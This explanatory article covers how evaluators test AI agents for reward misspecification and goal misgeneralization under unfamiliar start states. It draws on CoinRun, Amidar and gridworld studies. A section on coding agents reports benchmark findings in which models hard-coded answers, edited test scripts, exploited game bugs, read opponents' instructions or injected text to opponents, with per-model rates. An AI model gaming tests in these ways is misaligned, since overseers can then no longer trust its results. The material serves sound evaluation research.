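# Testing for reward misspecification under unfamiliar conditions before deployment

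## Why a wrong reward can pass every ordinary test

Reward misspecification occurs when the rule developers use to score an AI system during training gives high scores to behaviour they do not want. The fault can go unnoticed for a long time because training covers a limited set of situations, and in those situations the highest-scoring behaviour may also be the behaviour the developers want. To expose the fault before release, evaluators have to test the system in situations unlike those in training, where the highest-scoring behaviour is not the wanted one. Evaluators disagree about how to choose such situations and how much weight to give the results.

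### Rewards, policies and start states

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect points. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number of points set by the reward function. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions (strictly, a probability for each action in each state). An episode begins in a start state, and its return is the sum of the points the agent collects before the episode ends, often with later points counting for less. Training changes the policy to increase the return. Developers train language models in much the same way. The prompt is the start state, the answer is the action, and the points often come from a reward model, a neural network trained to imitate human or machine judgements of answers.

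All of this takes the reward function as given, but somebody has to write it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reward functions. The intended reward, termed the true reward in the paper, is the scoring rule that would capture what the designer wants, and usually nobody has it in full. Training uses only the proxy reward, which is the rule that the designer writes down or that a program learns from data.

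Designers settle for a proxy because their real aim is hard to measure or optimise. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but count clicks or minutes watched. The paper sorts the resulting errors into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, the proxy measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as the average speed of cars instead of the time people spend commuting. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right quantity in only part of the world, such as on highways but not on the side streets that take the overflow.

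The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the intended reward ranks outcomes. Almost every proxy probably fails this strict standard somewhere. A tester mostly wants to know whether the wrong ranking will lead an agent to act badly, which depends on the situations the agent encounters.

This is why distribution shift matters. The term refers to a change, between training and use, in the situations that occur or how often they occur. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace shifts to five possible sources: the states in which episodes start, the way the agent observes a state, the hardware or software that executes the policy, the way the environment responds to actions, and the mechanism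 that assigns rewards. They warn that an agent's performing well under one of these changes does not show that it will perform well under another. A change of start state alone is enough to show how a wrong reward can pass ordinary tests.

### A corridor with eleven cells

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and collects a parcel in cell 8 by passing over it. The designer intends to give 1 point for collecting the parcel, once per episode. Instead, she writes a proxy reward that gives 1 point for each move that ends in cell 10, at the far end. An episode lasts twenty moves, and the robot may use a move to stand still. Every training episode starts somewhere in cells 0 to 5.

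The best policy under the proxy is to walk right and then stay in cell 10. From cell 0 the robot arrives on its tenth move and earns 11 points; from cell 5 it arrives on its fifth and earns 16. Every route from cells 0 to 5 crosses cell 8, so the robot also collects the parcel. A tester who draws new starts only from these cells will never see it fail, however many tests she runs.

Starts in cells 6, 7 and 8 do not reveal the fault either. They are new to the robot, but the parcel still lies ahead of it or under it. The behaviour first goes wrong when the robot starts in cell 9. It steps right, stays there for 20 points, and leaves the parcel one cell behind its starting point. Fetching the parcel first would bring it to cell 10 on the third move and earn 18 points, so under the proxy the robot scores 2 points less for doing what the designer wants. When it starts in cell 10, the robot stands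 still, and fetching the parcel would lower its score by 3 points.

Now suppose the tester picks the starting cell uniformly at random from all eleven. One start has a 2/11 chance, about 18%, of revealing the fault. Ten independent starts all miss it with probability (9/11)^10, about 13%, and she needs fifteen to bring that below 5%. These odds are good because the corridor is short. In a corridor of 1,000 cells with the parcel third from the end (and episodes long enough to cross it), ten random starts all miss the fault about 98% of the time.

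More exploration during training would not have exposed the fault. The robot constantly visits cell 9 while it learns, but always with the parcel already on board, because it cannot get from cell 5 to cell 9 without crossing cell 8. From every training start, it is therefore impossible to reach cell 9 with the parcel still in cell 8. In an open room, a wandering agent could reach that state by going around the parcel. But evaluators pay close attention to start states because some situations never occur unless somebody sets them up.

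In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, on dirt paths rather than grass where possible, and does not consider that there might be lava. On every map without lava, her reward and a reward that also punishes lava produce the same behaviour, so no test on those maps can tell them apart. When the researchers added lava to the test map, a robot that optimised her reward exactly as written drove straight through it.

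This kind of fault can occur even when the reward's author is careful. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper on rewards that a program learns from human demonstrations, explains that if the demonstrations cover only part of the state space, the learned reward may explain all of them and still miss what the person wanted. A reward model for a language model can have the same problem. Suppose it gives longer answers higher scores. Its scores look right as long as the longer of two answers is also the better one, but they can be wrong for questions that deserve a short reply.

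### Distinguishing conditions

A start in cell 9 is an instance of a distinguishing condition: a start state, environment or input in which the best behaviour under the proxy reward is not the best under the intended reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea a precise form. They call one fully laid-out environment a level, written θ. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the return that policy π can expect in level θ under the intended reward R. The regret of the policy is its shortfall against the best possible policy in the same level:

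$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under the proxy has zero regret under the intended reward. It is C-distinguishing, for C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy has regret greater than C under the intended reward. In the corridor, starts 0 to 8 are non-distinguishing. From starts 9 and 10, the best policy earns 1 intended point and the policy that is optimal under the proxy earns none, so the regret is 1 and both starts are C-distinguishing for every C below 1.

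The definition is deliberately one-sided. A start counts as distinguishing only if pursuing the proxy from there does harm as measured by the intended reward. Cell 0 does not qualify merely because a robot that walks from there to cell 8 and stops does everything the designer wants but receives no proxy reward. Two reward functions can therefore disagree about many things in a level without the disagreement showing in a well-trained agent's behaviour.

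The third definition is a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case has α close to zero and β close to one. In the corridor, α is exactly zero. If users are equally likely to start the robot in any cell, β is 2/11. If they always start it at a charging dock in cell 10, β is 1, and a robot with a perfect test record never delivers a parcel.

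Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote these definitions for a related problem, in which a policy may pick up a "proxy goal" while training on the correct reward. The definitions only compare two reward functions, so they also apply to a proxy that a designer wrote by mistake. However, their theorems and experiments assume that a reliable reward is available in the distinguishing levels. That assumption does not hold for a designer's mistaken proxy, and they acknowledge that in practice rewards may be misspecified in exactly these corner cases.

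The definitions also refer to optimal policies, but real agents are seldom optimal. In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, a program drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The intended reward is based on commuting time, but the proxy is based on the average speed of all cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently, because the many cars on the highway then never had to slow down. The smaller networks had the same flawed reward but did not exploit it. Of the nine misspecified rewards in that study, five led to a drop in intended reward and four did not. An agent may therefore pass a test because the reward is sound, because the test condition is uninformative, or because the agent is not yet capable enough to exploit a flaw in the reward.

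### Three robots in cell 9

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the reward is wrong. Suppose a second designer writes the correct reward, 1 point for the parcel and nothing for cell 10, and trains her robot from cells 0 to 5. Walking right earns the full reward from each of these cells, so the robot may learn to walk right. If it does, it will also walk right from cell 9 and miss the parcel. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It occurs when a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new conditions.

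The two robots would look the same on film, but their reward functions score them differently. The first designer's reward function gives 20 points for the walk to the right and would have given 18 for fetching the parcel. The second designer's gives nothing for the walk and would have given 1 for a step to the left. An evaluator with access to the written reward should therefore check what it gives for the bad behaviour and for the good alternative, because the fix depends on the answer. Adding cells 9 and 10 as starting positions in training would give the second robot the feedback it lacked, but it would train the first robot to ignore the parcel more reliably.

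The best-known case of misgeneralization closely resembles the corridor example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for getting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, and placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is a different experiment, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no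 better at answering correctly.

A system can have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly as well. If the corridor is lengthened to sixteen cells while the proxy still rewards cell 10, a robot that has learned "walk right" and starts in cell 9 will leave the parcel behind, walk through cell 10, and end up at the far wall. It will have no parcel and 1 proxy point out of a possible 20.

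A robot can also fail through incompetence. A third robot, in cell 9 with the parcel uncollected for the first time, might shuffle to and fro or freeze. It fails to deliver, but that is not evidence of a wrong reward or a wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the contrast in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot smoothly and collected negative reward. Their definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the test setting. Their criterion for this, which they call provisional, is that a little further tuning should be enough to make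 the agent achieve it.

An incompetent robot can also pass a test by luck, since one that wanders aimlessly in cell 9 may stumble onto the parcel. To account for such luck, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it could not see it. They also counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that ran past the coin to the end.

Incompetence is hard to tell from misspecification because an undertrained agent can look exactly like one that exploits its reward. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced both in a five-by-five grid. The goal is worth 10 points and lies eight steps from the start, each step deducts a tenth of a point, and two pits end the episode with a penalty of 10. When Jueng changed the penalty into a reward of 5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs, although the best policy under that reward still goes to the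 goal, where it earns a discounted return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent kept falling into the nearer pit before it had learned what the goal was worth. With a pit reward of 20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time the best policy does so too. The best policy switches from the goal to a pit at a pit reward of about 7.8. Jueng admits to first mistaking the undertrained agent for a case of reward hacking, that is, earning a high proxy reward by behaviour the designer did not want.

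The label is debatable, because a reward of 5 for a pit ranks falling in above wandering about, while the original reward ranks them the other way round. By the strict standard of the 2026 survey, it is therefore misspecified too. But that misspecification does not explain why the agent fell in, and a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says more generally that an observed failure has to be traced to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, and not automatically attributed to the objective. Jueng could settle the matter by computing the best policy exactly, which takes moments in a grid of 25 cells. Nobody can do this for a language model, so evaluators have to compare the scores of the alternatives they can think of.

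### Where to look

A designer who suspects the fault in the corridor can test for it by starting the robot in cell 9. Much testing works this way, with the designer choosing what to change and observing the result. Other researchers doubt that designers will think of every change that matters, so they use a search procedure to look for the starting positions with the highest regret. A third group would examine the reward function itself instead of running the robot, which would show that the function rewards reaching cell 10 without the parcel even if no robot has yet done so. A fourth would copy the conditions of use as closely as possible, so a robot that will have a dock in cell 10 would be tested with the dock there. The choice among these approaches depends largely on three disputed questions: whether behaviour in a test carries over to use, whether repairing a bias found in a test really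 removes it, and what a pass proves when nobody knows which change in conditions will matter.

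## Tests in which the designer chooses what to change

People who build a training environment know which of its features always occurred together. They may know that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, that every episode began in the same corner, or that the tests attached to a coding task always matched the task's description. If two features always occur together in training, the training scores cannot show which one the agent responds to or which one the reward function actually rewards. A designer who has noticed the coincidence can build a situation in which the features do not occur together and observe how the agent behaves in it.

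The main argument for choosing what to change is that variety alone can leave out the change that matters. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels with different layouts, obstacles and enemies. The agents still learned to run to the right, because the coin's position never varied. Testing them on another 100,000 levels from the same generator would not have revealed this, but a handful of levels with the coin somewhere else would have. A designer who knows how the generator places coins can tell in advance that those levels are needed.

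The developer also learns what went wrong. If she moved only the coin and the agent then ignored it, she knows the coin's position mattered. An automatic search for bad levels, by contrast, may find a failure that somebody still has to interpret.

### The procedure, applied to CoinRun

The published experiments differ in their details, but together they suggest a common procedure:

1. List what stayed constant in training and what always occurred together.
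2. Change one item on the list, and leave everything else as it was, including the reward function.
3. Score the outcome by a measure that does not depend on the proxy reward.
4. Check that the agent is still competent under the new conditions.
5. Score the failed run with the training reward, and compare it with the score for the behaviour the designer wanted.
6. If that comparison is impossible or inconclusive, retrain an agent under the new conditions with the same reward.

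For CoinRun, the list would include the coin's position at the right-hand end, the wall next to it, the agent's start on the left, and the episode ending when the agent touches the coin. Items can concern the start state, the layout, the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) or the observation (what the agent sees). It helps to check each category, because researchers tend to skip some of them. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of published studies and found none that changed how the agent observes a state.

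Changing several things at once can hide the changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Suppose a tester lowers that probability to 0.3 and also mirrors the camera image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it cannot tell from its first observations that the start and the camera have changed. Varying one item at a time avoids this problem but misses faults that appear only when two things change together. A list of twenty items allows 190 such pairs, in addition to the twenty single changes.

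The independent measure matters because a run that exploits a faulty proxy gets full marks on that proxy. In CoinRun, the measure is simply whether the agent touched the coin. In other tests, the designer has to decide what she wants before she can score the agent. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes (excluding those in which the red line blocked the way). This is a fault only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. The training reward cannot settle which goal she meant, because pursuing either one earned the same reward throughout training.

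Competence needs a separate check. Besides counting deaths and dead ends separately, Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of a run τ. On one, the system is an agent pursuing some goal R. On the other, it is a "device", meaning a fixed rule d that reacts to whatever is in front of it. With prior weights η for the candidate goals and rules, the two explanations give the run these probabilities:

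$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and, on average, the agent explanation makes the runs more probable than the device explanation does. The researchers tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The 'goal-directed' probability was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful priors over goals are hard to define. In practice, a tester looks for cruder signs, such as whether the agent still jumps over obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

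Scoring the failed run with the training reward shows whether the reward or the agent's goal was wrong, as it did for the two robots in cell 9. In the CoinRun experiment, an agent that runs past the coin gets 0 points when it could have had 10, so the experiment is not an example of reward misspecification. It belongs here because moving the coin would also expose a reward that paid for reaching the right-hand end, with only the scores being different.

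Retraining can help when, as is often the case, nobody knows what the intended behaviour would have scored. If a new agent trained under the changed conditions with the old reward does what the designer wants, the reward was adequate there and the first agent lacked experience. If the new agent repeats the unwanted behaviour with more skill, the reward is more likely to be at fault. Two results from CoinRun suggest that its reward was sound. Moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

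The retrained agent has to learn from the same reward, or the comparison can't test that reward. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent generalized correctly when it kept learning on the changed levels but received no reward information there. That is interesting as a remedy, but a tester could not use it to determine whether the reward was misspecified.

A little variation is not always enough, either. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A tester who retrains with too little variation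 could wrongly blame the reward.

### When the first explanation is too coarse

Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agent does not pursue the coin, but not what it does pursue. In training, the wall was always at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to move right would behave the same as one trying to reach the wall. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues changed the dynamics so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going in all of them.

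They also examined the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the policy's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the estimate peaked when the agent stood just before a permeable wall, while the policy walked straight through it. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester who had examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

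In the keys-and-chests experiment, collecting keys coincided only partly with earning reward during training. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Walking over a key adds it to the inventory, opening a chest uses up one key, and the reward comes only from opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became the goal partly because the agent encountered them more often than it received a reward.

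The choice of measure matters here. An agent that collects 10 keys before opening 3 chests still opens every chest, so counting opened chests could miss the problem. The delay lowers the agent's score only if later rewards count for less or the episode ends too soon. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as their mostly non-distinguishing levels. In these, an agent that also values keys picks them up earlier than it should but still goes on to the chests. Their mostly distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and there the same agent makes long detours. They call this sorting approximate because it is based on the number of objects and ignores whether the agent can reach them. Designers will often have to rely on such labels, and a mislabeled level can make a sound agent look faulty or hide a real fault.

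### Which start states to try

An agent's own habits limit what it encounters, so start states need closer attention. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted states by how an agent could get to them. On-policy states are those that the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy from its usual start. A state is reachable if at least one policy, however odd, gets there with more than that probability. The other two groups follow by subtraction:

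$$S_{\text{off}}=S_{\text{reachable}}\setminus S_{\text{on}},\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}}=S\setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

Here S contains every state for which the environment's rules define what happens next. It excludes a screen of random pixels, which nobody should expect an agent to handle. Cell 9 of the corridor with the parcel still uncollected is in S but unreachable.

A trained agent running in its ordinary training environment encounters on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues regard performance on these states as the weakest evidence of generalization. To produce off-policy states, a tester needs some other policy. She can let the agent play for a while and then force it to take some random actions, or she can start it from a position that a human player reached or from the middle of another agent's game. None of these methods requires changing the environment, but the new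 position usually differs from the familiar ones in many respects at once, so a failure is hard to explain. The agent may also have visited the position while exploring during training, and an outside evaluator without the training records cannot rule this out.

Testing on unreachable states avoids both problems, because the tester edits the simulator directly. She can add or remove an object, or change one property of an object, and be certain the agent has never seen the result. Witty and colleagues advise choosing edits that reflect what is likely to vary in deployment.

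They tried this on Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player earns points by covering 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so they could edit its state, and trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. Filling in one segment before the start cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with less to do. The agent did worst when they filled in one to four segments and when they moved the player's starting position. In these games it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered one segment.

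The procedure would class this as a failure of competence. Standing still earns the agent nothing under the training reward, so there is no sign that the reward encourages it. The network's estimates of the points it would get are consistent with this. They were slightly too high or too low in ordinary play, but always too high from off-policy and unreachable states. A tester can compute the gap between estimated and actual points without knowing the intended reward, and a large gap suggests that the agent cannot handle the state it is in.

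Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of edited board and compared its score with the original agent's score in the original game. The agent trained with an extra segment reached 94% of the original score. The figures were 90% for random player positions, 77% for segments already filled in and 74% for one enemy shifted along its path. These boards were therefore playable, and the original agent's collapse on them was due to the agent itself. With some enemies removed, however, the retrained agent reached only 14%. Fewer enemies should hardly make the game harder, so something probably went wrong in that training run. A retrained agent's poor score is therefore not enough to prove that the conditions or the reward are to blame.

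Starting each training episode with 50 random actions gave the agents more varied experience and almost doubled the score from human starts and on all the edited boards. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation: an agent that learns to act well in more of the reachable states is less likely to rely on correlations that hold only in training, and this can help in unreachable states too. Such training cannot correct the reward, but it reduces the number of failures caused by mere confusion, so a tester who suspects the reward can learn more about the agent's goal or its reward from the failures that remain.

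The taxonomy by Wibowo and colleagues defines a start-state shift as a change only in how the environment sets up the situation at reset, before the first action. The setup includes the arrangement of the scene, so moving a coin counts as much as moving the agent. Differences in the states an agent visits later do not count. For example, an agent that updates its policy may begin to wander into a new part of the map, but the start distribution stays the same. A report that an agent "was robust to new states" is therefore ambiguous until the tester specifies whether she placed the agent in those states or it reached them by itself.

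### A start that exposed a wrong reward

The reward was sound in CoinRun and Amidar. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) tests flawed reward models by changing where the agent starts. The agent moves around a square that has a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. A simulated user labels individual moves as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels.

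The researchers compared their method with two baselines that collected moves for labelling by acting in the training environment. One tried to maximise the reward learned so far, and the other acted at random. Both always started in the lower left corner, close to the goal, and rarely came near the trap. The resulting reward models detected no unsafe states. They also extrapolated incorrectly, assigning high reward to continuing up and to the right past the goal.

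The researchers then moved the start to the opposite corner, next to the trap. Agents using the baseline reward models never reached the goal while avoiding the trap, and they got caught in it 75% of the time. This time the failure came from the learned reward, which did not penalise the trap. The planner was able to avoid the trap, because the same planning procedure steered around it every time when given the reward model from the researchers' own method. That method had asked the user about invented positions anywhere in the square, including inside the trap.

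They made a similar change in an image task, training the reward model on handwritten digits 5 to 9 and testing it on digits 0 to 4. The baseline that took its questions from the training distribution again did substantially worse than their method.

Most designers cannot expect results this clear, because the simulated users labelled every move by the true reward and the researchers knew where the trap was when they chose the new start. They describe the navigation task as a sanity check, designed so that unrestricted questions should do best. The experiment establishes that changing the start can expose flaws in a learned reward that looks adequate from the usual start. It does not measure how often a designer would think to try the right corner.

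### Coding agents and tests they can cheat

Developers commonly reward language models that write code for passing tests, because a computer can check this automatically. Passing the tests usually coincides with solving the problem, but a model can also pass by writing the expected answers into its program (hard-coding them) or by editing the test file. Three recent benchmarks use different methods to separate passing the tests from solving the problem.

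In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the task description. No correct solution can pass such tests, so any pass is a hack and can be identified without reading the code. Frontier models frequently cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been honest, tried to cheat without success, or recognised the contradiction as a test.

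Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) kept most problems solvable in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with the description, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could read and edit everything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases (at most ten) without the agent's knowledge. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspect. The researchers also checked for edits to the test files, had language models judge the code, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

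On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright hacking was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers once. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, edited the test script once. Claude Code also submitted "heuristic" programs for about 21% of the problems. These follow some method but do not solve the problem in general. For example, a program might work out the answer for small inputs and return a fixed answer for large ones. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, a much higher rate, though from a tiny sample.

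Hidden tests were an imperfect measure. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test because the test cases did not cover the inputs on which the programs go wrong. The hidden cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps, so this measure was less independent of the proxy than it looked. Hidden tests also raised false alarms. Of the 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests, four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a tester who examines only successful submissions will miss them. Gabor and colleagues point out that *ImpossibleBench* may undercount hacks for this reason. The language-model judges did better on the sound problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed nothing.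 The researchers expect judges to be less reliable on larger code bases.

Comparing the two benchmarks shows how much the exact change matters. GPT-5 hacked around 0% of the time on the altered contest problems in ImpossibleBench, but 44% of the time on the nine flawed problems in EvilGenie. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were around 5% and 33%. Gabor and colleagues suspect that models are more willing to hard-code a valid answer that differs from their own than a plainly false one. They also consider some of the hacks in ImpossibleBench, in which a model corrected a wrong test, arguably desirable, even though the instructions forbade changing the tests. The designer's independent measure is therefore open to dispute even when a pass has only one possible explanation.

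The benchmarks also seem to give different results for stronger models. Gabor and colleagues ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, with the same basic tools and found no significant trend in hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking declined as ability rose. The most likely explanation is that stronger models can solve more of the solvable problems without cheating, whereas greater ability doesn't help them pass impossible problems honestly. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hacking may have moved to harder tasks. If so, a tester should choose tasks near the limit of a model's ability, because the hacking won't show up on easy ones.

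In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models playing text-based games a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat. In single-player games, these were a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, the model could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software checked every action and recorded when a model used one of these opportunities. In three puzzles with five levels of difficulty, most of the five models tested cheated more as the puzzle got harder.

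The main comparison covered 21 games and 12 models. Each model completed five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. The table gives the share of runs with at least one hack for seven of the models and the average over all 12.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Inserting text for opponent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
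| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

The rates for each kind of opening matter more than the averages across them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in more than a third of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely exploited the bug but often targeted the opponent's instructions. A test with only one kind of opening would have ranked these models wrongly. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rates, but not to zero. In a separate series of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again,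 so a test that stops after one game can miss a habit that forms later.

Automatic detection also has a drawback, because the software counts any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the model routinely opens every file and then solves the puzzle itself. The figures are best read as how often models used a forbidden loophole, and for the hidden file they may overstate how often models intended to cheat.

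These benchmarks cannot establish that a model's training reward was misspecified. The companies' training rewards are not public, so an outside tester cannot score a hack with the reward that shaped the model. High hack rates are consistent with a training reward that favored passing tests by any means, but they do not prove it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, avoided this problem by training a model themselves. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on coding environments whose reward could be hacked. On held-out ImpossibleBench contest problems, its hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on impossible versions of larger software tasks and on short text tasks that state an exploitable grading rule. The experimenters already knew that the reward was faulty, and the contest problems revealed it, but someone who had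 tried only one of the other two test sets might have dismissed the result.

### Why not simply fix the reward?

A sceptic may argue that chosen tests are redundant because they catch only faults that somebody already suspects. A designer who suspects that her reward function gives credit for reaching the end of the corridor could correct the function, and one who does not suspect this will not run the test.

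It is much easier to name a suspicion than to specify a reward. To test whether an agent has learned only to go right, the designer just has to move one coin. A correct reward has to give the right score in every situation the agent may meet, including those unrelated to the suspicion. In coding, even with hidden test cases, Gabor and colleagues had no automatic score that separated every real solution from every sham one. Yet it is easy to write one test that contradicts the task description, and a pass on that task clearly shows that the agent followed the test instead of the description. Similarly, the method of Reddy and colleagues relies on users who cannot write down their reward function but can recognise a trap when they see one.

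Testing a mistaken suspicion also does little harm. If the agent passes, the designer has lost only the time it took to run the test. If she had changed the reward because of the same suspicion, the change would have gone into training and might have introduced a new fault. She may also be right that the agent will fail even though the reward is correct. In CoinRun there was nothing in the reward to fix, and the designers could find that out only by running the agent.

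The objection still partly holds, because someone has to suspect the problem first. Listing what stayed constant in training helps, but the list contains only what its author thinks of as a feature. In the keys-and-chests maze, the top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent has already collected. Langosco and colleagues noticed that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those displayed keys too. They had changed the ratio of keys to chests, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing the inventory display beforehand.

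## Letting a search find the revealing conditions

A program could have exposed the agent's pursuit of the displayed keys even if its author had never thought about the display. It would generate mazes with varying numbers of keys and chests, compare the agent's score in each maze with the best possible score, and show the designer the worst cases. She could then watch those episodes and work out what had gone wrong.

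The second view of testing is that designers should describe the range of conditions an agent might meet and let an algorithm find the bad ones. Describing a range is easier than listing suspicions. A maze designer can specify that the cheese may lie on any free square without ever having wondered whether the agent prefers one corner. Designers are also poor judges of which conditions will cause trouble, and some that look easy turn out to reveal failures. An algorithm can also examine far more conditions than a person can, which matters most when failures are rare.

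### The cost of waiting for a rare failure

A tester who picks episodes at random has to run at least a million of them to be confident that an agent fails less often than once in a million episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car at least that far before it could justify selling it.

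Random testing can miss rare failures even in simulations that take little compute. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing, using fewer than 300,000 episodes per agent. After training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, someone sampling episodes at random would need to run more of them than the training had used, and most testers stop long before that.

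The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability f(x) that the agent fails from start x. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which the training run had already recorded. To find a failure, the tester draws a batch of starts from the usual distribution, runs the agent only from the start with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

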